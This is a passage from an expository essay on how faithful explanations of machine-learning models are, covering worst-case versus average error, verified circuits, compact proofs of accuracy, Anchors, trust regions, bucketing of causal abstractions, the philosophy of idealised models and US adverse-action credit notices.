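|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on every input | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 on 10% of inputs | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 on 4% of inputs | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 on 2% of inputs | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A percentile doesn't depend on the size of the errors beyond it, so the 95th percentile makes the last two explanations look perfect. The mean of the worst 5% of errors includes them. It is also an upper bound on the mean error of any group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs, including groups that nobody has thought to check.

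None of these figures shows which inputs the explanation fails on. In the last row, a group that makes up 5% of applicants has a mean error of about 0.02 if the failures are scattered, but 0.4 if they all fall within that group. Reporting the worst subgroup's error distinguishes the two cases, but only if the evaluator has chosen the right groups in advance. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, because the samples would have been too small.

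### The case for averages

Averages are useful because they are easy to estimate by sampling. If errors lie between 0 and 1, about 740 random inputs are enough to estimate the mean to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, however many possible inputs the model has. Only about 37 of those inputs belong to the worst 5%, so the estimate of the error there is much rougher.

The maximum error can also be uninformative. "y = C" is wrong on one input in eight and the opposite rule, "y = not C", is wrong on the other seven, yet both have a worst-case error of 1. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one participant notes that using the worst result instead of the average would prevent errors from cancelling, but would give less information about how wrong an explanation is.

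If the score is badly defined, its maximum falls on unimportant inputs, such as sentences where a near-zero denominator inflates the circuit score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on other sentences, where the full model's preference changed a lot.

Sometimes people want to explain a model's average behaviour. A participant in the same discussion gives the example of asking why a model does well on a validation set in order to predict whether it will do well elsewhere. An explanation that leaves out random noise inside the network would do badly in an input-by-input comparison, even if the noise is irrelevant to that question. This is a fair defence of averaging as long as the explanation leaves out only noise. Friedman and colleagues suggest that their simplified models may have dropped features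 that were weak on familiar data but necessary on unfamiliar data, and such features could not be distinguished from noise by an average over familiar data.

The worst input may also never occur, and then it hardly matters to a bank that wants to explain ordinary decisions. It matters more when someone has a reason to look for it, such as an applicant who would get a loan by submitting it. Random testing offers little protection in that case, because the largest error in a sample may be smaller than the true maximum. Ruling out a larger error requires checking every input or proving a limit that holds across the whole domain.

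## Can an explanation be guaranteed faithful for every input in a domain?

A guarantee of faithfulness for a model f and an explanation g has the form

d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ δ for every x in Z

A guarantee of faithfulness needs a stated domain Z, a stated tolerance δ, and a proof that also covers untested inputs. For the rule "y = C" on inputs where "A and B" is false, the proof consists of checking six inputs, and δ is 0. A computer can also check every input to a model with 30 yes/no variables, which have about a billion combinations. It can't do so for a model with 100 such variables, or for one that takes continuous values such as pixel brightness.

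A proof for a continuous domain has to reason about whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a network takes one number x and computes

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 0.9)

and a circuit keeps the first unit and replaces the second with zero, so g(x) = max(0, x). At x = 0.8 the two agree exactly. They also agree at every x within 0.05 of 0.8, because the second unit stays at zero there. Within 0.2 of 0.8, x can reach 1, where the circuit is off by 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the guarantee holds up to a distance of 0.15 from 0.8 and fails beyond it. We don't need to test any of these inputs, since the second unit's value never falls as x rises.

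Programs called neural network verifiers automate this reasoning by calculating limits on each unit's value from the limits on earlier units. These limits can be too loose. If x lies between 0.6 and 1, the network's output lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and the circuit's between 0.6 and 1. These two ranges alone allow a difference of 0.6, three times the true maximum. Verifiers get tighter limits by tracking what the two outputs have in common and splitting the domain into smaller pieces. A verifier may prove the claim, find a counterexample, or run out of time before doing either.

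### Circuits with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verifiers to circuits. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's output on every image that differs from one of a set of chosen images by at most a small ε at each pixel. To check a circuit, they place a copy of it beside the full network, feed both the same input and use the verifier to test whether the outputs stay within δ of each other across all these images. The main experiments compare only the scores for the correct class.

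They find circuits with a greedy search. It starts with the full network and works backwards from the output, deleting each component if the remaining circuit still passes a check. The ordinary version of the search checks the circuit on three images of the same class, and the verified version checks it on the whole ball around each of the three. The table shows how often the ordinary circuits passed when Hadad and colleagues verified them afterwards. (A filter is a component that scans an image for one pattern.)

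| Images | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that pass | Ordinary size | Verified size | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

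The ordinary search took less than half a second on average. The verified search took much more computing time and produced circuits with a few more components, but those circuits passed in every case.

The ordinary search was a weak baseline, though. It tested no altered images and kept deleting components as long as the three images stayed within the tolerance, so many of its circuits probably ended up close to the limit. The pass rate also depends on what the circuit has to preserve. On the digits, it rose to 73% when the correct class only had to keep half its margin over the second-highest class, and fell to 6% when every class's score had to stay within a fixed distance of the network's.

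Hadad and colleagues also certify that a circuit stays within the tolerance when the ablated components take any values the network can produce on some input in the ball, instead of setting those components to zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test. On the photographs, where the tolerance was strict, the verified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplified the network.

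This stricter requirement also helps with a weakness of greedy searches, which can stop too early because removing one component may break a circuit when removing two would not. Suppose a network outputs yes when an odd number of its components output yes, and one component copies input B while two others copy input A. The two copies of A cancel, so the output is B. Removing any single component changes the output on some inputs, but removing both copies of A leaves it unchanged on every input.

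That cannot happen if the circuit has to work for every value of the components outside it. One of those values is the true one, so putting a component back never breaks a faithful circuit. A single greedy pass therefore finds a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. The proof assumes that the ablated components can take any mixture of values from different inputs. In a real network some mixtures never occur, and including them makes the requirement stricter. For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues also calculated a lower limit on the size of any circuit that meets the requirement. Some of the greedy circuits were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller circuit meets it.

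### Single layers of language models

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify sparse autoencoders and transcoders one layer at a time because, they say, verifiers don't yet scale to entire language models. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, record the layer's internal values and consider every mixture of those values. The verifier then computes an upper bound on the error that the autoencoder or transcoder makes in any one value. Because the guarantee starts from the recorded values rather than the sentences, it may miss some values that the layer would take on other versions of the sentence.

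An attack that searches for bad inputs gives a lower bound on the largest error, and the verifier gives an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers, so the growth in error is not just a product of loose verification. Ladner and Althoff retrained one layer's autoencoder with the verifier's bound in the training objective, which lowered the certified error by about 90%.

Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably remained after rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2, whose prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced a single word. If the model behaves differently after a rewording, a faithful explanation should differ too. An autoencoder that always showed the same features would pass a stability test without explaining the model's behavior.

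*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies claims about a network's internal steps. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that detect repeated names. For each of 60 sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that the word a head attends to most stays the same under any small change to the vectors that represent the words. For the smallest changes, they succeeded on all 60 sentences with one head but on only one sentence with the other. The second head's role may therefore be much more fragile, although both heads had fallen into the same category when inspected on the unaltered sentences.

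For deeper layers, their certificates are weaker than proofs because one error term comes from sampling. They multiply that term by 1.5 or 2 for safety, and they found no counterexample in 450 tests.

### Proofs about a model's accuracy

These certificates hold near particular inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves limits that cover a model's whole input domain, but only on its average accuracy. The team trained 151 one-layer networks to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. According to the explanation, a network's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the number's size, and the network copies the number it attends to.

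Running a network on all 16.8 million sequences proves its accuracy exactly and requires no explanation. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip cases, assuming the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, and gives a lower bound on accuracy. Gross and colleagues compare this worst-case assumption to an ablation that inserts the most damaging values instead of zeros or averages. They use the proof's length, counted in arithmetic operations, as a measure of simplicity, and its tightness, the bound divided by the true accuracy, as a measure of faithfulness.

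They tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Splits the network into three paths and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also uses the account of attention to group cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, but combines worst cases more crudely | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
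| Also approximates two of the three paths | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Some other short proofs established an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, which is useless.

The gap between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose a network is right whenever two contributions add up to more than zero, and both depend on the same input number. For one number they are 5 and −4, and for another they are −3 and 4, so the sum is 1 in both cases. If a proof takes the worst value of each contribution separately, it gets −3 − 4 = −7 and cannot count the network as right. Adding the contributions for each input number first gives 1, which is enough to prove the network right on both.

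Gross and colleagues also compared networks while holding the type of proof fixed. The explanation implies that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This was closer to the truth in some networks than in others, and the bounds were tighter in those networks. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this difference accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness, which is a moderate relationship on a toy task.

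The resulting theorem is about the model's accuracy, so it tests the explanation only indirectly. A tight bound from a short proof is evidence that the explanation's simplifications lose little that matters for accuracy, but it doesn't explain the model's mistakes. A loose bound is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or the proof may use it badly. Checking every sequence gives a perfect bound without any explanation, so tightness means little unless we also know the length of the proof.

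For larger models, the main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues could approximate the matrix that governs attention with little error. But when they approximated each of its component matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no meaningful guarantee. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

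Later work has used compact proofs to choose between explanations. Two teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms for networks trained on operations from group theory. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned both accounts and a new one into proofs, and the new account gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended formal proof to a part of modular addition networks that earlier explanations had left as a black box. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because these proofs take account of many qualities of a good explanation.

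People still write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but part of the attention mechanism must still be understood before a formal proof is possible.

### Why guarantees are expensive

Verification is NP-hard even for networks built from simple units such as max(0, x), so the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with network size. Verification is usually faster than that, and on the four small image networks the verifier ran out of time on only 1% to 5% of the ordinary circuits that Hadad and colleagues checked for input robustness. The difficulty is clearer in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of its attention patterns, and their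 attacks failed to break 90.9%. About half of the patterns were therefore neither certified nor broken, after some 45 minutes of computation per sample.

Finding the smallest faithful explanation requires a search as well as verification. A network with 72 filters has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible circuits. Faster searches give weaker guarantees. A binary search introduced by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham needs about seven checks for 72 filters, but it guarantees only that at least one component of the resulting circuit is indispensable. A search guaranteeing that no single component is unnecessary can need thousands of checks.

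The same problem arises with input features, because even if removing any feature would make a rationale insufficient, a smaller sufficient one may exist. In general, finding the smallest sufficient rationale requires comparing combinations of features. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) showed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that this task is NP-complete for decision trees and harder still for neural networks.

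A global explanation can be easier to compute than a local one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, look for one set of features that determines the output on every input. The only such set from which no feature can be removed is the set of all features that ever affect the output, so a search can check each feature separately. This search is fast for a decision tree, and for a neural network it takes a number of verifier queries proportional to the number of features. For linear models, the local version is easier. Being easier to compute does not make a global explanation simpler to read. For example, the global set for "(A and B) or C" is {A, B, C}, which includes every feature.

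### Guarantees that allow exceptions

A guarantee is easier to meet if the explanation only has to hold with high probability instead of always. For example, when only A and B are yes, the rationale {A} has a sufficiency of 3/4 if all inputs are equally likely. It therefore passes at a required probability of 75%, although it fails as an exact rationale.

Random testing can estimate this probability even for a model that no verifier can handle, but the resulting guarantee can hide the same failures that an average score hides. There are still exponentially many feature sets to choose from.

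*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) builds a probabilistic guarantee into training, following Wäldchen and colleagues (2024). Its image classifier, Arthur, sees only a few concepts that another network has selected from the image. One selector, Merlin, is trained to pick concepts that lead Arthur to the right class, and another, Morgana, is trained to pick concepts that mislead it. Arthur can also decline to answer. If Arthur is usually right with Merlin's concepts and rarely gives a wrong answer with Morgana's, the concepts Merlin selects should carry real information about the class.

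Jacovi and Goldberg found that in classifiers that first select a few words, the position of those words could secretly signal the answer. Morgana addresses this problem because, if Merlin and Arthur agreed on such a signal, she could send it for an image of the wrong class.

Arthur's error rates are easy to measure, but the formal guarantee also depends on two quantities that nobody can, in general, estimate from data. One describes how features correlate across classes, and the other compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation for the method and don't calculate the guarantee in their experiments. The guarantee would apply only to classifiers trained in this way, so it wouldn't cover a loan model that a bank already uses.

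### What a small ball covers

The main objection to verified circuits is that the balls contain very few realistic inputs. In the digit experiment, ε was 0.01, and another handwritten 7 would differ from the original by much more than that in many pixels. The problem is worse for text. The changes that Zhang and colleagues allow cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest sentence with one word or word piece replaced, so the original is the only actual sentence in the ball. Ladner and Althoff's synonym sets are more relevant to real use because they start from sentences that people might write.

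Defenders of such partial guarantees can reply that the guarantees rule out errors that sampling misses. Suppose the difference between a circuit and a network depends equally on all 784 pixels of an image. If we raise or lower each pixel by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is 28 times the effect of one pixel. In the worst case, the effects add up to 784 times the effect of one pixel. Random noise would practically never reveal this case. An attack might find it quickly, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no bad input exists. The reply is strongest where someone may tamper with the input.

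Larger balls would cover more inputs, but the circuits would be less simple. When Hadad and colleagues increased ε from 0.01 to 0.05 on the digits, none of the ordinary circuits passed, and the verified circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

Verification could also support claims about new images if combined with random sampling. An evaluator could fix one circuit, draw new images at random and try to verify that the circuit is faithful throughout the ball around each. The share that passed would estimate how often the circuit is faithful on both a new image and slightly altered copies of it. Hadad and colleagues instead searched for a separate circuit for each group of three images, so their results don't show how often any single circuit is faithful on other images.

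## Can we find the inputs on which a partly faithful explanation holds?

A verifier takes a region of a given size and checks whether an explanation is faithful throughout it. We can also choose the level of faithfulness we want and search for the inputs on which the explanation reaches it. We then know where the explanation works, instead of having only a single score. We can list these inputs by hand for the rule "y = C", which fails on only one of eight inputs. For a real model, we have to search for the boundary of this set and describe it in a form that readers can use.

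### Anchors

A reader can't tell from a LIME explanation which other inputs it applies to. For example, LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader may then wrongly expect "not" to help in other reviews. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, proposed in *Anchors* (2018) explaining an output with an if-then rule instead. One such rule is that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", their model almost always classifies it as positive, whatever the other words are.

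Two numbers describe such a rule:

- **Precision** is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original input.
- **Coverage** is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule.

Suppose we want to explain why "(A and B) or C" returns yes when A and B are yes and C is no. With equally likely inputs, some of the candidate rules are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
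| No conditions | 62.5% | 100% |
| A is yes | 75% | 50% |
| A and B are yes | 100% | 25% |
| A and B are yes, C is no | 100% | 12.5% |

Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a required precision. If we require 95%, that rule is "A and B are yes". If we require only 70%, "A is yes" qualifies and covers twice as many inputs.

A large model has too many possible rules to check them all, so the search builds them up:

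1. Start with the empty rule, which covers every input.
2. Extend it in every possible way by one condition that is true of the original input.
3. Estimate the precision of each new rule by running the model on random inputs that satisfy it, with most of the runs going to rules that are hard to tell apart.
4. Keep the ten most precise rules and extend them again.
5. Among the rules that reach the required precision with 95% confidence, return the one with the highest coverage.

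The guarantee applies only to precision, and a rule with higher coverage may exist. The guarantee also depends on how the method draws its random inputs. For text, the method replaces the words outside the rule with similar words, so precision is measured on these altered sentences and not on the reviews people write.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on unseen cases from three datasets, with three models each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and fell short of the required 95% for two of the nine models. Coverage was low, with an average rule applying to between 1.1% and 28.6% of cases. Choosing a set of rules that overlap little increases coverage. For one model that predicts re-arrest, a random rule covered 4.8% of cases, while ten well-chosen rules covered about half.

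They also asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs on new cases or answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for an income model, the students answered in 43.1% of cases and were always right. After seeing one LIME explanation, they answered in 89.2% of cases and were right in 68.3% of those. LIME therefore led to more correct answers (61% of all cases against 43%), but also to wrong answers in 28% of cases. For the re-arrest model, however, students were right in about 98% of the cases they answered after one explanation of either kind, and they answered more often with LIME.

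Near the model's decision boundary, a rule may have to list almost everything about the input. For one person, whom the model gave a 57% chance of a high income, the rule had nine conditions. Such a rule is precise, but the reader learns little from it except that the case was close.

*ReasonX* (2026) confirmed that raising the required precision lowers the coverage of Anchors. The paper's own method takes its rules from a surrogate tree. These rules were more precise and more general on average, but also longer. For some inputs, the method returned no rule.

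### Trust regions

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, start from an existing explanation, such as a LIME attribution, and search for the largest box around the input in which the explanation's fidelity stays above a threshold. A box of half-width w contains every input whose features each differ from the original's by at most w.

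The network f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 0.9) and the circuit max(0, x) show how the search works. We start at x = 0.8 and allow an error of 0.1:

| Half-width tried | New inputs to sample | Share that fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1 | 1/8 | too wide |
| 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 | accepted |
| 0.15 | 0.65 to 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.95 | 0 | accepted |
| 0.175 | 0.625 to 0.65 and 0.95 to 0.975 | 1/2 | too wide |

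Further steps approach 0.15, the true answer. The search samples only the part of each box that it has not yet accepted, which makes failures easier to find. In the last row, half of the new inputs fail, compared with only one in 14 inputs in the whole box.

At a half-width of 0.2, ten random samples would miss the failures about a quarter of the time, and 100 samples practically never would. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the probability that Q random samples miss the worst failures is at most e^(−pQ), where p is the share of inputs whose fidelity is within a chosen margin of the lowest. Since p isn't known in advance, they estimate it from the samples, but this estimate can't account for a small region of failures that no sample has hit.

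Such pockets get harder to find as the number of features grows. In one of their tests with d features, the explanation fails first at two opposite corners of the box, and the true half-width is 1/d. They report widths close to this for up to 10,000 features, which uniform sampling alone shouldn't achieve. With 100 features and 1,000 random points, none is likely to come near a corner, and by my calculation the search should accept a box about five times too wide. The search's starting range may have helped. They also offer two strategies that sample more densely around selected points, one of them around points where fidelity is already low.

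On images, medical records and credit files, the regions for LIME were usually much wider than those for SHAP at a fidelity threshold of 0.75. But SHAP was typically exact on the input itself and LIME often was not, so a wider region doesn't make LIME the better explanation. For one credit file, SHAP had a region but LIME had none, because LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even on the file itself.

A region also lets people reuse an explanation. On the credit data, reusing LIME explanations saved about 80% of the model runs needed to explain every file. To save this much, Dhurandhar and colleagues counted a file as covered even if only the most important 60% of its features fell inside the box. The guarantee doesn't extend to those files, although their measured fidelity mostly stayed above the threshold.

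The evidence for a trust region is weaker than the proofs for Hadad and colleagues' circuits, but finding a trust region requires only the ability to run the model.

### Several programs for one network

For internal explanations, the region is a set of inputs on which a program correctly predicts the results of swaps. Early work looked for the largest set on which the program predicted every swap, so a single failed swap ruled out a set. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger allow some failures and assign different programs to different inputs.

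In the addition task, GPT-2 small adds three numbers X, Y and Z. Programs that keep the numbers separate match the network up to layer 4, and only the program that holds the complete sum matches it at layer 11. Between these layers, the other programs partly match the network, which suggests that it is at different stages of the addition for different inputs.

At layer 7, they divided up all 1,000 possible inputs as follows:

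1. For each program, test swaps between every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if the program predicts both results, 0.5 if it predicts one and 0 if it predicts neither.
2. For each program, collect inputs one at a time, starting with those that have the best scores, while the average score stays at or above a chosen level.
3. Assign the largest collection to its program, remove those inputs and repeat.
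4. Assign any remaining inputs to the trivial program, which holds only the complete sum.

The strength of the resulting explanation is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial program, and its faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Assigning every input to the trivial program gives an IIA of 100% but a strength of zero, while assigning them all to a program that adds X and Y first raises the strength to 100% and lowers the IIA.

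In the addition task, combined programs were stronger than single ones when the required IIA was 90% or more, but not when it was 80%. A second task used logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", with 64 possible inputs. When the required IIA was 100%, single programs covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, every program covered all 64 inputs.

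Combinations cover more inputs than a single program partly because of how the method works. The first round finds a set for the best single program, and later rounds can only add inputs, so the size of the gain is more informative than the fact that there is one. Pîslar and colleagues also test swaps only between inputs assigned to the same program. If two programs each get half of the inputs, half of all possible swaps go untested. The procedure returns a list of inputs, so a reader would need that list to know which program applies.

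### Bucketing

Li and colleagues add a step that recognises new members of the region. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model gets right, so that its mistakes don't count against the explanation.
2. Search for a place in the network that seems to hold one of the program's variables.
3. Link two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted result in both directions, then extract a cluster, or "bucket", in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
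4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to.

Finding the largest possible cluster is NP-hard, so the search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links in turn and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the cluster densest.

On the task "(A and B) or C", Li and colleagues deliberately started with a program that had only the output y and no inner steps. They found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold y, with an IIA of about 0.78. Bucketing then split the inputs by whether "A and B" is true.

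The split makes sense if that place holds only C. When "A and B" is false, y equals C, so a copy of C matches a copy of y. With all eight inputs equally likely, a place that holds only C gives the predicted result for 52 of the 64 swaps, or 81%, which is close to the measured 0.78. All 12 failures are swaps between an input where "A and B" is true and one where it is false. The score of 0.78 therefore combines two regimes and doesn't mean that the explanation was slightly wrong everywhere.

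Li and colleagues then made "A and B" a separate variable and repeated the procedure at an earlier place that partly matched this variable. This time the inputs split by A. The two passes recovered the whole formula, though Li and colleagues had written the task and knew what to look for.

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The proposed explanation is that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the person there. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The main bucket mostly contained questions about statements near the beginning or end of the list, which matches what earlier researchers found by inspecting each position.

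A simple classifier that admits questions about the first three statements and the last one gave an IIA of 90%. Another that used sparse autoencoder features raised it to 98%. The simple classifier is easier to use because a reader can tell from the question and the list whether the explanation applies, while the other requires running the model and the autoencoder.

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the place where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country and continent. The best candidate had an IIA of only 14.3%. Bucketing produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, while the remaining cities scored very low. Li and colleagues conclude that the candidate does not represent language in general. That conclusion is sound, because the explanation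 predicts that a swap between two cities that share a language will change nothing, so a place that had no effect on the answer would pass the same test.

### Choosing inputs after seeing the results

Any explanation can look faithful if the evaluator keeps only the inputs on which it works. Coin tosses correctly predict a yes/no model's output on about half of its inputs, and keeping only those inputs gives a perfect score. The score would fall to about 50% on new inputs, because the kept inputs differ from the rest only by chance.

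A proper check therefore fixes the region first and then tests the explanation on new inputs inside it. Predicting which bucket an input belongs to is a different test. Li and colleagues' classifier for the cities reproduced the buckets with 90% accuracy, which shows that the buckets follow a real pattern in the network but doesn't show that the explanation is right inside them.

Stopping a test when the score looks good is a milder form of selection. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes an "anytime-valid" evaluation of swaps, whose statistical guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops. The method evaluates an explanation supplied to it. If earlier swaps determined the region, the evaluation would still need new swaps.

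The size of the region matters because small clusters appear by chance. In the experiment with ten statements, Li and colleagues tested swaps among 512 prompts and found that 24% of the pairs were linked. If those links had been scattered at random, the largest fully linked cluster would have had about eight prompts, so a bucket of that size would be no evidence of a pattern. A bucket of a hundred prompts would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

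A region can be large, easy to describe and reliable on new inputs, and still provide no support for the explanation. For example, the mistaken account of the network that computes "(A or C) and (B or C)" had an IIA of 69% over all swaps. On the half of inputs where C is yes, its IIA is 100%, and it would stay at 100% on new inputs of this kind. But every output in this region is yes, before and after every swap, so the mistake doesn't affect the score, and the explanation "always yes" would also score 100%.

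To detect this, an evaluator can count the swaps inside the region for which the explanation predicts a changed output. There are none where C is yes. The buckets that Li and colleagues found in their logic task differ in the same way. When "A and B" is true, the output is always yes, so swaps within that bucket provide no evidence about what the place in layer 7 holds. When "A and B" is false, C differs between the two inputs in half of the 36 possible swaps, so those swaps should change the copied value of y. Success on them is evidence that the place carries C.

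## How faithful is faithful enough, and how should it be reported?

The rule "y = C" is a false account of the model "(A and B) or C", but someone who knows where it fails can use it safely everywhere else. People disagree about whether such a rule also explains the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes a traditional view that only true explanations provide understanding, and reports no consensus on whether that view suits explanations of AI. Suzuki and Wang think institutions should design AI governance on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful.

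### Explaining with a false model

Physics students learn how a block slides down a frictionless plane, although no such plane exists. On a 30-degree slope with slight friction (a coefficient of 0.05), the frictionless formula overstates the block's acceleration by about 9%, which is often close enough. On a 2-degree slope, the formula predicts that the block will slide, but friction holds it still. Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion like the frictionless plane an idealisation.

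In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) argues that explanation methods such as LIME produce idealised models of networks. Critics object that these methods only rationalise a network's decisions, because LIME's linear model computes something very different from the network and sometimes predicts a different output. Fleisher accepts both differences but denies that they rule out understanding. The ideal gas law has the same two defects. It treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, and its predictions are accurate only under certain conditions, yet a student who learns it understands something new about gases.

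Some false models are simply wrong, so Fleisher lists three signs that a distortion is an idealisation:

- **Simplification.** The distortion makes the model simple enough to understand. A person could work through LIME's linear equation with pen and paper.
- **Flagging.** The distortion marks something as making no difference, often by setting it to zero. The gas law does this with the forces between molecules, and LIME does it when it greys out parts of an image.
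- **Focus.** The distortion sets aside things that do make a difference, so that one pattern stands out. Biologists who model how vampire bats share food assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which lets them isolate the long-term benefit of sharing.

These signs are evidence but not proof, and Fleisher also expects an idealised model to predict well. He concedes that current methods may often fall short, since they disagree with one another and people can manipulate them. He claims only that a partly unfaithful explanation can in principle give real understanding.

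Flagging and focus look the same to a reader. The rule "y = C" leaves out A and B. This is harmless when C is yes, because A and B then make no difference, but the omission matters when C is no, because A and B together then decide the output. A reader who sees only the rule can't tell which kind of omission it is. Fleisher's account of flagging relies on a competent user who recognises the false value at once, and loan applicants can rarely do that.

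Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) had already raised this problem in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They also compared explanation methods to scientific models, but were more pessimistic. They argued that experts can use an approximation well because they know where it breaks down, while someone who doesn't know its limits will at best fail to understand it and at worst be misled. Fleisher replies in a note that their worries about scientific models are misplaced, given what philosophers have since said about idealisation. His reply answers the claim that false models can't explain, but not the concern that readers may be misled if they don't know what the model leaves out.

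### When does an idealisation become a deception?

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad, and asks what separates good distortions from bad ones. In one of her examples, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, the national health institute saved computation by assuming that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. The shortcut might have been harmless in a model that nobody used to assign blame.

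Sullivan proposes four checks, done in order, each of which has to fit the others. First, the explanation must have a purpose that suits the situation. Second, the way it simplifies must be justified. Third, it must pass a test that reflects the values behind that way of simplifying. Fourth, the people who receive it must understand its purpose and limits.

For the test, she considers explanations that aim to distort only what makes no difference, and gives three possible rules:

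| Rule | What it requires | Result for "y = C" |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The explanation matches the model on every input | fails on 1 input of 8 |
| Elimination | Removing any features the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the decision unchanged | fails on 1 input of 8 if removing a feature means setting it to no, and on 4 if it may take any value |
| Probability | Another rule holds with more than a chosen probability | passes at 80% with the map rule |

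Sullivan doubts that the probability rule suits people asking why a particular decision was made, since they want the actual reason, not the most probable one. She thinks it could be appropriate for finding faults in a model. She concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail these rules, but she bases this on a review of earlier experiments and did not run the tests herself.

An explanation can also pass a technical test and still be deceptive. Some methods are so flexible that a company can choose whichever explanation its users will find agreeable, a practice Sullivan calls explanation hacking. A loan applicant can also mistake advice for an account of the decision. "Reduce your debt and apply again" may be sound advice even if the model refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's sex. Sullivan thinks leaving out the main reason is legitimate in this case, but only if the applicant knows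 that the statement is advice.

Sullivan also suggests giving people several explanations, each with different weaknesses, as chemists do when they use two incompatible models of molecular bonds. An attack designed to fool LIME may not fool SHAP. But someone has to decide what to do when the explanations conflict, and too many can confuse people. She therefore thinks this may work only for engineers who audit models.

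### The credit notice

The notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants show that an explanation's use can partly determine how faithful it must be. Under the official interpretation of the rules, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender does not have to describe how a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons.

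Congress had two purposes in requiring the notices. It wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve or correct errors. A lender that gave easy advice instead of the real basis might serve the second purpose but would defeat the first.

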